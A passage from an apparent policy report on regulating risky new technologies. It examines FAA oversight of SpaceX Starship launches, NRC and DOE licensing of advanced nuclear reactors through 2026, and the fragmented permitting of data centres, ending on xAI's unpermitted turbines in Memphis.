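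The FAA no longer prefers the 2005 table. Its August 2025 draft guidance, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, objects that the table ignores prior knowledge about the rocket and its operator. The guidance recommends keeping the reference class after the second flight and updating it with the rocket's own results, which prevents the sudden jump in the estimate that the 2005 method can produce when it drops the reference class.

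Under the draft, operators should also check that their reference classes are meaningful. One example groups 67 early flights by new operators according to whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new. The rockets failed in 10 of 14 flights in one group, 4 of 27 in another and 5 of 26 in the third. The last two rates are too close to justify separate groups. According to the draft, developers who "fail fast" generally have more early failures than those who try to remove every weakness before launch. This is a good reason not to treat Starship's early flights like those of a traditional government rocket.

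### When repairs change the estimate

SpaceX usually changes Starship after a failure, so an old failure may be of little use in predicting the next flight. But an operator always has a reason to claim that it has solved the problem. The 2005 guide let the FAA adjust its estimate of the probability of failure for repairs, new designs or the quality of the company's work, but only within the confidence bounds. After two failures in eight flights, even a very convincing repair could not lower the estimate below 0.10, and evidence of poor quality control could not raise it above 0.46.

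Under the 2025 draft, repairs after an accident are a normal part of a rocket's development and usually leave its record unchanged. An operator may give earlier flights less weight if it has enough evidence that the repair works, or after a major redesign, such as a much larger stage or a different type of engine.

Giving old flights less weight can raise the estimated probability of failure. With the simple Bayesian method, two failures in eight flights give an estimate of 3/10. If a redesign makes those flights half as relevant, they count as one failure in four, and the estimate rises to 2/6, or 0.33. Halving the weight removes the equivalent of three successes and one failure.

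The draft includes a check for estimates that are too optimistic. Let N be the number of flights from the previous failure to the latest one, and P the probability of failure predicted for the latest flight. The operator should reconsider its method if

N < 1 ÷ (1.5P)

With a predicted failure probability of 5%, the right-hand side is 13.3, so a second failure within 13 flights of the first would call for a review. If two flights in a row fail, N is 1, and the operator should reconsider unless it had predicted at least a 67% chance of failure. Two consecutive Starship flights failed early in 2025, a few months before the FAA published the draft.

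### The first flight and its 63 corrections

SpaceX received its first Starship launch licence on 14 April 2023 and launched six days later. Several engines failed and the rocket began to tumble. The destruct system fired, but the rocket took much longer than expected to break up. The delay was the most worrying result for public safety, because the risk calculations depended on being able to destroy a stray rocket quickly.

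The engines also broke up the concrete under the launch pad. The launch shattered windows and sent ash-like particles as far as 6 miles, and debris spread much farther than expected, according to FLYING's *SpaceX Pitches High-Frequency Starship Operations at Kennedy Space Center*. Ground tests at lower power had not shown what the full thrust would do to the pad.

SpaceX led the investigation under FAA supervision. The FAA closed the investigation in September 2023 and listed 63 corrective actions, including a stronger launch pad, changes to prevent leaks and fires, and more testing of the destruct system. SpaceX had to complete the actions that affected public safety and obtain a change to its licence before flying again in November. The investigation thus served as a hold point, although SpaceX supplied most of the evidence for ending it.

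### Debris over the Caribbean

On 16 January 2025, Starship's upper stage broke up during the rocket's seventh flight and scattered debris over the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory. The FAA confirmed minor damage to one vehicle there but no injuries. On 28 February, it approved the eighth flight while the investigation into the seventh was still open. Six days later, the eighth flight's upper stage broke up in the same part of the flight. Debris was visible from Florida and the Bahamas, and the two accidents closed airspace as far north as Orlando, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA update grounds SpaceX Starship labeling failed booster landing as ‘mishap’*.

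The FAA could approve the eighth flight without being sure that SpaceX had found and fixed the fault, because it only had to decide whether anything connected with the accident still endangered the public. SpaceX later attributed the January failure to unexpectedly strong vibrations and the March failure to a fault in an engine. If those explanations are right, waiting for the first investigation to end would probably not have prevented the second accident. But the risk to people under the flight path depended on how often the upper stage failed there, whatever the cause.

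In May 2025, before the ninth flight, the FAA extended the aircraft hazard area, the airspace closed to aircraft during a launch, from 885 to 1,600 nautical miles. The old area ended well short of the Turks and Caicos, which are about 1,400 nautical miles from Starbase. The FAA attributed the change to a new safety analysis that took account of the accidents and to SpaceX's plan to reuse a booster for the first time. It also required SpaceX to launch outside the busiest hours for air traffic.

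A higher chance of failure enlarges the hazard area even if the debris would fall in the same places. If the chance of failure is 10%, the operator has to close the airspace wherever a failure would have more than a 10-in-a-million chance of hitting an aircraft, to keep the overall risk below one in a million. If the chance of failure is 50%, the cutoff falls to 2 in a million, so the closure has to extend farther from the debris's likely path.

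That same month, the FAA raised the number of launches permitted each year from 5 to 25, although the upper stage had just failed twice. The increase depended on an environmental review of effects such as noise and harm to wildlife, not on the rocket's reliability, and every launch still had to meet the separate safety limits.

### The redesigned rocket of 2026

On 22 May 2026, SpaceX launched Starship's twelfth flight, the first of the heavily redesigned Version 3. After the stages separated, the booster failed to restart all the engines it needed and hit the Gulf of Mexico hard. The FAA declared the flight a mishap and required SpaceX to investigate. According to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026), the FAA promised to be involved in every step and to approve the final report. OKDIARIO's *SpaceX’s Raptor 3 was meant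 to fix Starship’s reliability problem* reports that the debris stayed inside the hazard area and that no aircraft had to divert.

The FAA closed its review on 13 July (BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight*, 2026). On the thirteenth flight, later that month, only five of the 13 engines needed for the booster's landing restarted, and the booster again hit the water hard (Sibnet's *SpaceX провела испытательный полет корабля Starship*). The upper stage came down intact in its target area in the Indian Ocean.

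The second hard landing shows that a closed review is poor evidence that SpaceX has fixed the fault. The FAA may still have been right to let SpaceX fly, because nobody was in danger where the booster fell. But the weakness of that evidence will matter more when Version 3 boosters return to the launch site, where a landing failure would be much closer to people.

Some failures may not enter the rocket's record. Under Part 450, an operator can identify the damage it expects a test to cause before the test takes place. The 2025 draft excludes such damage from the definition of a mishap and counts it as neither a failure nor a success. SpaceX can therefore attempt difficult tests without an investigation each time it loses a stage. But if the operator and the FAA classify too many losses this way, the record will contain less information about how often the rocket fails.

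In September 2026, the FAA licensed Starship's first orbital flight, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Clears SpaceX For Starship 14 Flight* (2026), and SpaceX launched it on the 28th. Earlier flights were suborbital, so the upper stage would come down in the ocean even if its engines did not restart. A stage in orbit must fire its engines to come down at a chosen place.

The FAA has also completed environmental reviews for new launch routes, upper-stage landings at Starbase and emergency landing areas in the Pacific (FAA, *SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project at the Boca Chica Launch Site*). Starship orbits towards the east, so it must cross Mexico to land in Texas. Its record of landings at sea will be important evidence of whether it can do this safely, especially if the Version 3 design stays the same for long enough.

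### Is it safe to learn by flying?

FLYING reported that SpaceX wanted 25 launches a year to collect data faster and refine a fully reusable rocket. Flights reveal problems that ground tests miss. The first flight exposed faults in the launch pad and the destruct system, and the seventh produced stronger vibrations than SpaceX had seen in ground tests. A faster schedule also builds a record sooner, since 30 flights take six years at 5 a year but just over 14 months at 25.

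However, repeatedly flying and redesigning Starship is much better for finding faults than for proving that few remain. Thirty flights without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one in ten, and only if the rocket stayed much the same. SpaceX learns quickly because it changes the design often, but those changes make older flights less useful for predicting the next one.

The Air Line Pilots Association, a North American pilots' union, told the FAA in 2025 that falling debris could well hit and destroy an aircraft. It also questioned whether the FAA was properly prepared for an unexpected breakup. In response to concerns about the January accident, SpaceX said that Starship had stayed within its planned flight corridor and that any surviving debris would have fallen inside the designated hazard area.

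Part of that area may remain open to aircraft until a rocket fails. The FAA then activates a debris response area, and controllers keep other aircraft out and direct those inside to leave. This avoids closing a large area for every launch, but pilots already inside may have only minutes to react. After the March accident, the FAA reported disruption to about 240 flights. Closing a larger area in advance partly addresses the pilots' objection but causes more delays. OKDIARIO cites an FAA estimate that the larger areas for new routes could affect more than 13,000 commercial flights a year.

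Before the ninth flight, the British government asked the United States to consider moving the launch or changing its route, because of the danger to the Turks and Caicos and other British territories. The FAA said it was in close contact with Britain and the other affected governments. It closed more airspace and moved the launch to a quieter time, but let SpaceX keep the site and the general route. An international treaty makes the United States liable for damage its rockets cause abroad. The treaty would help the islanders get compensation, but they had no formal say in whether SpaceX could launch over them.

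People near Starbase object to the noise of launches, the damage to wildlife habitat, and the closure of the public beach and the only road to it. The FAA concluded that, with protective measures, the launches would not significantly affect the environment. Environmental and local groups sued the agency in 2023, arguing that it should have done a fuller environmental study, but a federal judge ruled for the FAA in 2025. SpaceX says it works to limit the disruption. The residents' objection is strongest on launch frequency, because noise or a road closure that is tolerable five times a year may not be at 25, and SpaceX now wants to launch far more often than that.

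### The FAA's workload

The FAA's space office had 158 staff in August 2024, about two-thirds of whom worked on licensing. The number of launches and reentries it licensed grew from 9 in 2012 to 124 in 2023, according to Unmanned Airspace's *GAO reviews how FAA’s commercial space licences help manage airspace*. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that staff shortages had forced the FAA to do some inspections remotely and limited its ability to investigate accidents.

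Companies also complain about these shortages, because they delay licences. The president of an industry group told Congress in 2024 that the consultation before an application could take years. SpaceX's head of flight reliability asked Congress in 2023 to double the office's funding. FAA officials blamed many delays on difficult or incomplete applications and expected reviews to get faster with practice. By June 2025, the FAA had issued eight Part 450 licences, two of them after the 180-day deadline. By March 2026, it had issued 14 (FAA, 2026).

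Part 450 increases the need for expertise at the FAA, because judging a method that a company has invented is harder than checking whether the company has followed a detailed rule. An industry advisory group reported in 2023 that the FAA had too few experts for this work, and that operators therefore had to supply more detailed documents.

The FAA also relies on operators to investigate their own accidents. Operators know their rockets best and hold most of the data, but they also want to fly again soon. In 2023 the GAO recommended that the FAA evaluate the whole process and set criteria for when an operator may lead an investigation, and the FAA agreed. The GAO warned that the FAA could not be sure the process was effective without such an evaluation (Payload's *The GAO Calls on the FAA to Improve its Mishap Investigation Process*).

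### From 25 launches a year to 456

In October 2026, the FAA began an environmental review of SpaceX's proposal to launch far more often from Starbase. Jspace News' *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan* (2026) compares the limits:

| Stage | Launches a year | Landings a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 review, as later revised | 5 | 15 |
| 2025 review, in force now | 25 | 50 |
| Proposed first phase | 100 | 200 |
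| Proposed second phase | 456 | 912 |

The proposal has two phases, and the second would average nearly two launches every weekday. The FAA is assuming that half of all launches and landings would take place between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. It will compare the proposal only with leaving the limit at 25 launches, although it could learn more about the effects of an intermediate number by studying a final limit of 50 or 100. The second phase would depend on the results of the first only if the FAA put a hold point between them.

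The safety limits apply to each launch and each reentry, with no limit on the total risk for a year. If every launch just met the limit of 0.0001 expected casualties, 25 launches a year would cause one casualty every 400 years on average, and 456 a year would cause one every 22 years. Reentries from orbit have a separate, equal limit, so they could double the risk. A person exposed to the maximum individual risk at all 456 launches would face about a 1-in-2,200 chance of death or serious injury each year from the launches alone.

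Most launches should be well below these limits if Starship becomes reliable, and the same person is unlikely to face the highest risk every time. But the per-launch limit allows the total risk to grow in proportion to the number of launches, whereas an annual limit would make SpaceX reduce the risk of each launch as it launched more often.

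## Licensing new reactor designs in the United States, 2019 to 2026

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants most of the safety evidence before a reactor starts, because a failed reactor may contaminate the land around it for decades. SpaceX, by contrast, can learn from Starship's failures because most of the debris falls into the sea. Much of the safety evidence for the more than 90 power reactors now running in the United States, all cooled by ordinary water, came from earlier reactors of the same type. Several companies now want to build reactors cooled by molten salt, liquid sodium or gas, but these types have a much shorter operating record.

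In 2019 the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write licensing rules that would work for any type of reactor. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide licence applications faster, and that August the Department of Energy chose the first companies for a programme of test reactors that do not need an NRC licence. The NRC now has more test results than in 2019 but fewer staff to assess them.

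### Why rules for water-cooled reactors fit badly

Until 2026 a company could apply under Part 50, the two-step procedure that dates from 1956, or under Part 52, which since 1989 has allowed a single licence to build and operate. Both contain detailed requirements based on what can go wrong in a water-cooled reactor. For example, the emergency cooling rule adopted after the hearings of the early 1970s limits the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel, because hot steam makes them brittle.

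Some new designs have no such tubes. Their fuel is tiny ceramic-coated particles, and their coolant is a molten salt that stays liquid at close to atmospheric pressure, so a broken pipe would not release a burst of steam. The temperature limit isn't relevant to such a reactor, but the company still has to ask for an exemption. Ashley Finan of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, told a 2016 Senate hearing that this was like judging electric cars by the specifications for catalytic converters, as Longstreth and colleagues recount.

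Exemptions take time and money, but the larger problem is that they remove rules about steam without adding any for hazards such as salt that corrodes pipes or sodium that catches fire in air. The NRC's staff and the applicant have to work out during the review what the applicant should prove about those hazards.

Some supporters of nuclear power did not want new rules. In a 2018 study, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology predicted that writing them would take several years and probably would not speed up licensing. The rules, called Part 53, did take several years to write and came into force on 29 April 2026, so it is too early to judge whether they will speed up licensing.

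### What Part 53 changes

Under Part 53, the company proposes measures of the plant's total risk and targets for them, then shows that its design meets the targets. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm K&L Gates, describes probabilistic risk assessment as central to this process. Rasmussen's team used this method in 1975, and it mostly played a supporting role under the older rules. Under Part 53 it helps determine which equipment must meet the strictest standards, how the company plans for emergencies and how much security the site needs.

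The requirements are also graded, so a plant that could do less harm may need less protection. A company can propose its own number of control room operators if its analysis supports the figure. It can load fuel at the factory if the reactor cannot start a chain reaction on the way to the site. Developers can also complete licensing in stages (NRC, 2026). If a company licenses one plant and later asks the NRC to certify the design for use elsewhere, the earlier findings about the design bind the staff and the advisory committee, but not the commissioners or the public. This avoids repeating work but makes it harder for the staff to correct a mistake in the first review.

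Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that NRC officials expect reviews under Part 53 to take 18 months or less, and that one official thought the cost of an application could fall by half or more. A draft NRC analysis from 2023 estimated that a single applicant and the agency would together save $54 million to $68 million. These forecasts were made before anyone had used the rule.

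The main technical weakness is the shortage of data. *Nuclear power's new rule book* (Joslin, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual methods of risk assessment are inadequate for new designs because they rely on the operating records of water-cooled reactors. It recommends making more use of computer simulations of how parts fail, and assuming that some parts will fail when there is too little data on them.

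Suppose an accident at a new reactor requires a fault that occurs once in 100 years, followed by the failure of two safety systems. If each system fails independently once in 1,000 demands, the accident should occur once in 100 million years (0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.00000001 a year). But if one system is new and the analyst assumes that it always fails, the estimate becomes once in 100,000 years. If the new system then went through 300 tests without a failure, the analyst could use the rule of three to conclude that it fails no more than about once in 100 demands, which would bring the estimate to once in 10 million years. The tests still would not show that the system is as reliable as its designers believe.

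### Oklo, Kairos and TerraPower

The first companies to apply had to use the older rules. The results below cover four applications for reactors not cooled by water, with times measured from application to decision.

| Reactor | What the company asked for | Decision | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklo's Aurora, Idaho | Licence to build and operate | Denied, January 2022 | 22 months |
| Kairos Power's Hermes, Tennessee | Construction permit | Granted, December 2023 | 26 months |
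| Kairos Power's Hermes 2, Tennessee | Construction permits for two reactors | Granted, November 2024 | 16 months |
| TerraPower's Kemmerer plant, Wyoming | Construction permit | Granted, March 2026 | 23 months |

Oklo applied in March 2020 to build a reactor that would produce 1.5 megawatts of electricity, about a thousandth as much as a large plant. The company argued that such a small reactor could be safe with far fewer systems and that its application could be much shorter. The NRC's staff first reviewed the worst accident that Oklo considered credible and how the company had decided which equipment mattered for safety. They asked for more information about both. The NRC denied the application because Oklo had not supplied enough, but the company was free to apply again.

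Oklo and the NRC disagreed about the same kind of judgement that Clifford Beck's staff had made in the 1950s with their "maximum credible accident". A small reactor contains less radioactive material, which limits the harm it can do. But the NRC could not confirm that Oklo had found the worst accident without knowing which other accidents the company had considered and why it had ruled them out. The refusal was therefore reasonable, though 22 months was a long time to review an application whose main fault was missing information.

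Kairos asked for much less. Hermes will test a design cooled by molten salt, producing 35 megawatts of heat and no electricity. The company had worked through many technical questions with the NRC before it applied, and it needed only a construction permit, which requires only a preliminary design. Before Hermes can run, Kairos must supply the final design, the results of its remaining research and the reactor's operating limits. The review of Hermes 2, a pair of similar reactors on the neighbouring site, took 10 months less than the Hermes review, partly because the staff could reuse their earlier work.

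TerraPower's plant is a commercial power station designed to produce 345 megawatts of electricity. Like Fermi 1, it uses fast neutrons and liquid sodium. Instead of a conventional containment building, it relies on several barriers, including the fuel and the coolant, to hold back radioactive material. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the NRC had left its final judgement on these barriers to the operating licence, when adding a containment building would be impractical. Justice Douglas had raised the same worry about Fermi 1, though not about one particular part of the design. The objection is strong because by then the only remedy for a serious fault might be to abandon a finished plant.

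The number of months each review took is by itself a poor measure of how well the NRC handled the case, because Oklo wanted permission to operate, while Kairos and TerraPower postponed many of the hardest questions.

Applicants also pay for the NRC's time. *Making SMR Projects Blue Chip Investments* (Cohen and Comello, 2024) estimated that a company would probably spend over $100 million on the reviews needed to reach an operating licence, including its own costs of answering the NRC's questions. The NRC has since cut its hourly charge for advanced reactors to $148, less than half its normal rate. At that rate, 30,000 hours of staff time would cost $4.4 million, so most of the $100 million would be spent on the company's own tests and analyses, which the lower fee does not reduce.

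### Prototypes as safety evidence

Under NRC rules, an applicant with an unusual design can support its safety case with analysis, tests of the parts and experience with similar equipment, as long as these also show how the safety features affect one another and provide enough data to check the computer models. Alternatively, it can test a prototype across the range of conditions the commercial plant might meet, including accidents. The NRC may require extra safety equipment, a more remote site or tighter operating limits while the prototype runs.

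Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*, an article from a pro-nuclear research group, makes much the same case for prototypes as Harvey Brooks did in 1956. Without a prototype, a company finds its mistakes in the first commercial plant, where they cost the most to fix. The article acknowledges that a large reactor takes too long and costs too much to build only as an experiment, but one small enough to travel by lorry is much easier to test first.

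### The DOE's test reactors

The DOE can authorise reactors for research and demonstration without an NRC licence. In May 2025 Trump's Executive Order 14301 set a goal of having three new test reactors outside the national laboratories reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026. That August the DOE chose 11 projects from 10 companies, which had to pay their own costs. Freedom Bunker (2026), a site that reposts articles favourable to the industry, lists five steps to approval:

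1. A partnership agreement between the company and the DOE.
2. A nuclear safety design agreement, on the safety basis for the design.
3. A preliminary documented safety analysis.
4. A final documented safety analysis.
5. A readiness review of the finished reactor before it starts.

The DOE grants permission in stages and can add hold points after a reactor starts. Oklo's Groves-1 reached criticality in August 2026, but the company could not use the reactor freely for research and training until the DOE cleared a final hold point. Oklo announced the clearance in November, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

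Seven new designs had reached criticality by late November 2026. Five belonged to the pilot programme or its successor, and two were experiments at a government centre in Nevada.

| Reactor | Developer | Place | Criticality in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZiaCore | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Nevada | April to May |
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Idaho | 4 June |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | Utah | 18 June |
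| Unity | Deployable Energy | Idaho | 30 June |
| Aalo's test reactor | Aalo Atomics | Idaho | 4 July |
| Groves-1 | Oklo | Texas | 5 August |
| eVinci test reactor, one-fifth scale | Westinghouse | Nevada | 24 August |

Antares took less than ten months to go from selection to criticality, which is impressive engineering. Comparing that time with the length of an NRC review is misleading, because the company did not have to show that Mark-0 could safely produce commercial power for decades.

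### What a near-zero-power test shows

A reactor is critical when each fission causes, on average, exactly one more, so the chain reaction neither dies out nor grows. A reactor can hold this state while producing only a few watts. An experiment at this power shows whether the designers correctly calculated how much fuel the core needs and how strongly the control rods affect it. It also gives the company practice in making fuel, assembling a core and running it under written procedures.

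But the core stays almost cold, so the test leaves out most of what can hurt people. After the reactor shut down from a run at 10 watts, the fuel would give off less than one watt of heat and would need no cooling system. The test also cannot show how the fuel, pumps and pipes hold up under heat and radiation over several years.

Such a test would have missed the bowing fuel rods at EBR-I and the loose lining that blocked the coolant at Fermi 1. Westinghouse's experiment was a little more informative, because the company repeated it at 663°C and could see how temperature affected the chain reaction. It still did not test whether the design can remove the heat produced at full power.

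In late October the DOE approved the safety analysis for Kaleidos, a 1-megawatt reactor from Radiant. The analysis was the first in the programme to cover full-power operation. Radiant plans to run the reactor for the equivalent of 60 days at full power. Antares has dismantled Mark-0 to make room for Mark-1, which it wants to run at full electrical power for six months in 2027.

Sixty days of operation without a serious fault would show, with 95% confidence, only that such faults occur less than about 18 times a year. Six months would lower that limit to about six times a year. A prototype can therefore reveal a bad design quickly, but it cannot show that a core would melt less than once in 10,000 years.

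### Using DOE and military tests in a commercial application

A company that sells electricity still needs an NRC licence. In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule on how an applicant can use evidence from reactors that the DOE or the military has authorised and tested. The Army's own programme, Janus, awarded up to $2.2 billion in August to five companies to build small reactors at military bases.

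The applicant can submit the earlier analyses and test data, but it must show how they satisfy the NRC's requirements. It must also identify any difference between the test reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety, including differences in design, site and hazards (ExecutiveGov). The NRC may then look less closely at issues resolved in the earlier work. In November the agency issued voluntary guidance on how to prepare such an application (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

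Suppose a company has run a 1-megawatt reactor in the Idaho desert for six months and wants to build a 20-megawatt one beside a factory. Its measurements of how the fuel behaves might apply directly if the temperature and radiation are the same. The company would need new proof that the reactor can cool itself after a shutdown, because the larger core has 20 times as much heat to lose. The desert tests would also provide no evidence about the danger from a fire or explosion at the factory.

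The NRC received 136 separate comments on the proposal. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, opponents included the Union of Concerned Scientists and energy agencies from Oregon and New York. They argued that some military data might be secret, that the DOE and the military accept different levels of risk, and that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently and added a passage confirming that the safety standards had not changed.

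The rule is sensible for measurements, since making a company repeat a sound fuel test because a different agency had supervised it would be wasteful. The opponents' objection is much stronger when the evidence is a DOE judgement, such as a decision that a certain accident is too unlikely to consider. The DOE promotes nuclear power and had a presidential deadline to meet, so its position is close to the AEC's in 1956.

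At a Senate hearing in May, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, promised that there would be no "rubber-stamping", but did not directly answer questions about how the NRC would check the data (FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*). If the company agrees, NRC staff may observe parts of the DOE's process to help them understand how the DOE reached its conclusions, but a company with something to hide could refuse.

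### Fees, staff and deadlines

The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) shows that industry fees supplied $929 million of the agency's $1,001 million budget for fiscal year 2026, or about 93%. Cohen and Comello argue that this reliance on fees prevents the NRC from studying a new technology before someone applies to use it, because there is no applicant to charge. The fees also discourage small companies from asking questions early. Longstreth and colleagues recommend funding the NRC from general taxation instead.

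Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on licence renewals within 12, with limits on fees to enforce the deadlines (POWER, *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify*, 2026). The fee limits took effect on 1 October 2026, but the NRC has left fixed deadlines for final decisions to a later rule.

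A fee limit makes costs predictable and gives managers a reason to avoid pointless questions, but it can make a necessary question expensive for the NRC. Suppose the limit is $3 million, and the staff have used 20,000 hours at $148 an hour when they discover a problem with the reactor's cooling. If resolving it takes another 10,000 hours, the applicant pays only $40,000 more and the NRC has to find about $1.4 million elsewhere. The later the staff found a problem, the more reason they would have to let it go.

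The NRC's workforce also shrank by 16%, from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), which draws on a GAO report. About 740 people left and 270 joined. Nine in ten departures were resignations or retirements, and only four were dismissals. The steepest losses may be over, since the NRC hired 55 people and lost 68 from April to June 2026, after hiring 17 and losing 289 in the previous six months. But the White House's budget for 2027 would cut staffing by another 7%.

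The experience of the NRC's staff matters more than their number. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told the Senate that the agency had lost very senior people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". Reactor companies, which raised $4.6 billion from investors in 2026, can pay former NRC staff far more than the government does. Congress gave the NRC new powers over hiring and pay in 2024. GAO's *Nuclear Power* found that by July 2026 the agency had used them only for bonuses to 18 people and had not finished the planning tool meant to identify which skills it lacked.

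The NRC fills some gaps in its expertise by hiring the DOE's national laboratories. Sandia, for instance, develops the program the NRC uses to simulate severe accidents, and Oak Ridge develops one for calculating what is in the fuel. Without the laboratories, the NRC would struggle to check a company's calculations for molten salt or sodium reactors. However, many reactor developers also use the laboratories for tests and advice. Few other places have the expertise, so the NRC has to make sure that the people checking a design did not help develop it.

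### A narrower role for the advisory committee

The NRC is also narrowing the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose doubts the AEC overrode when it approved Fermi 1. A rule that the NRC published on 17 November 2026 would limit the committee to the reviews the law requires and to safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy". The rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December (The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026)).

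Under the rule, the NRC would no longer have to send licence renewal applications to the committee. The committee would also stop reviewing the NRC's safety research every three years, and would lose its right to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The NRC could still ask the committee for a particular study.

There is a good case for the first change. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports new reactors, interviewed regulators and committee members and concluded that the committee's reviews of water-cooled reactors were slow and generally not useful, while its reviews of new designs were valuable. The case for the other changes is weaker, because outside experts are most useful when they can raise a problem the agency has not asked about, and the whole rule would save only about $390,000 a year.

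### Was the NRC needlessly slow?

Cohen and Comello found that a new reactor took six to seven years to get from its first official review to an operating licence, with little certainty that the NRC would accept its new features. NuScale, which designed a small water-cooled reactor, first approached the NRC in 2008 and applied in 2017. The review took almost 42 months. Cohen and Comello blamed the fees, the unfamiliar technology and an overly cautious culture. The president went further in the executive order, accusing the NRC of "throttling" nuclear power to protect people from very remote risks.

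The best evidence that reviews could have been faster is the review of the first BWRX-300, a small water-cooled reactor. The NRC approved its construction in September 2026 after a 14-month review, having earlier estimated 36 months for a similar permit. Even TerraPower's sodium-cooled plant got a construction permit in under two years.

By 2010 companies had applied to build 28 reactors, and the NRC had expanded to more than 4,000 staff to review the applications. Most of the projects collapsed because of cheap natural gas, weak demand for electricity and high building costs, so slow reviews do not explain why the United States built so few reactors. Applicants also caused some delays, as Oklo did by not supplying information. The BWRX-300 is a smaller reactor of a type the NRC has regulated for decades, so its 14-month review may be a poor guide to how long it should take to review a new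 type.

The NRC was probably too slow with familiar technology, because its staff knew enough to decide sooner. There is much less evidence about whether it was too slow with new types of reactor, because no company has yet obtained an operating licence for a modern commercial design that isn't cooled by water.

### Speed, the White House and independent judgement

Critics of the recent changes worry more about who controls the NRC than about any one deadline. In February 2025 an executive order required the agency to submit its regulatory decisions to the White House before making them final. That June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. According to Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had placed staff at the NRC, and the team's leader there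 reportedly said he expected the agency to "rubberstamp" designs the DOE had approved. Another member of the team, a lawyer who helped oversee the rewriting of the NRC's rules, later joined the board of a company that makes reactor fuel.

Stein replies that the NRC was never wholly independent of the rest of government, and that only the commissioners can issue a reactor licence. Joslin and colleagues add that independence does not guarantee safety, and that the Environmental Protection Agency has saved many lives although it has always answered to the president. Their example offers limited reassurance because they credit that record to presidents who were concerned with safety, whereas Executive Order 14300 treats excessive caution as the main problem. A commissioner who has seen a colleague dismissed may also find it harder to refuse a licence that the White House wants, even if the law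 leaves the decision to the commission.

The GAO reported that most of the people it interviewed, including NRC officials, were not concerned about the agency's ability to ensure safety or review applications on time. This evidence is useful, but half of the outside organisations had hired former NRC staff, so they were hardly disinterested. The GAO also said it was too soon to tell whether more efficient procedures had made up for the staff losses. NRC officials thought they could save about 300 full-time posts, which would still leave the agency about 180 short of its 2024 workforce.

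The NRC's workload is likely to grow. In 2024 it expected 25 applications for small and advanced reactors by 2029. Crowell told the Senate that the agency was meeting its ambitious schedules because it was reviewing applications almost one at a time, and that reviewing several different technologies at once would be harder (EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*). Commissioner Douglas Weaver answered that the agency was changing how it reviewed reactors, not just asking fewer people to do the same work faster.

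Nobody has shown that the NRC approved an unsafe reactor under this pressure. But it is too early to judge from the permits issued so far, because a construction permit leaves many of the hardest questions open and the plants are years from running. The risk of approving an unsafe reactor is greatest at the operating licence stage, when the company will have spent its money, the fee limit will discourage long reviews, and the NRC may have few staff left who have examined a sodium-cooled or salt-cooled reactor.

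## Power, air and grid permits for data centres

No authority examines a data centre as a whole, the way the NRC examines a reactor before it lets anyone run it. An American company that wants to build a data centre applies separately for permission to use the land, pollute the air, take water and connect to the grid. State and local bodies make most of these decisions, and each considers only its own subject. This includes decisions about large compute facilities, which are data centres with enough specialised chips to train or run the most capable AI models.

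### Who grants which permit

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) found that no federal permit applies to every data centre project. A company needs federal approval only if its project has particular features, such as a site on federal land.

| Subject | Who usually decides | What they consider |
|---|---|---|
| Land use | Town, city or county | Zoning, noise, traffic |
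| Air | State or local air agency, under federal law | Emissions from turbines and backup generators |
| Water | State agency | Water taken for cooling, waste water |
| Grid connection | Local utility, on terms its state regulator approves | Whether the wires can carry the load, and who pays for new ones |

Any of these bodies can stop a project that the others have approved. *Data center site selection strategy update* (Prisco, 2026) reports that a data centre in Fort Meade, Florida, had local approval but failed because of its water permit. Virginia now requires a noise study before zoning approval for sites that use 100 megawatts or more.

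The terms of a grid connection mostly concern money. Pennsylvania's model terms cover customers that need at least 50 megawatts. According to K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026), such a customer pays for any network upgrade that the utility would not otherwise have needed, and signs a contract that runs for at least five years after its demand has built up. These terms protect other customers from paying for upgrades built for a data centre that is later abandoned.

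None of these authorities asks what the computers will be used for. A company training the world's most capable AI model needs the same permits as one storing photographs, if their buildings use the same power and water. The grid rules come closest to considering this, because thousands of chips training a model start and pause together, so the site's demand for electricity can swing within seconds. Grid engineers need to know about these swings but have no reason to ask what the finished model could do.

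### The Memphis turbines

xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, opened a data centre called Colossus in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents, photographed 35 turbines from the air. Together they could generate about 420 megawatts, and thermal images suggested that 33 were running. None had an air permit.

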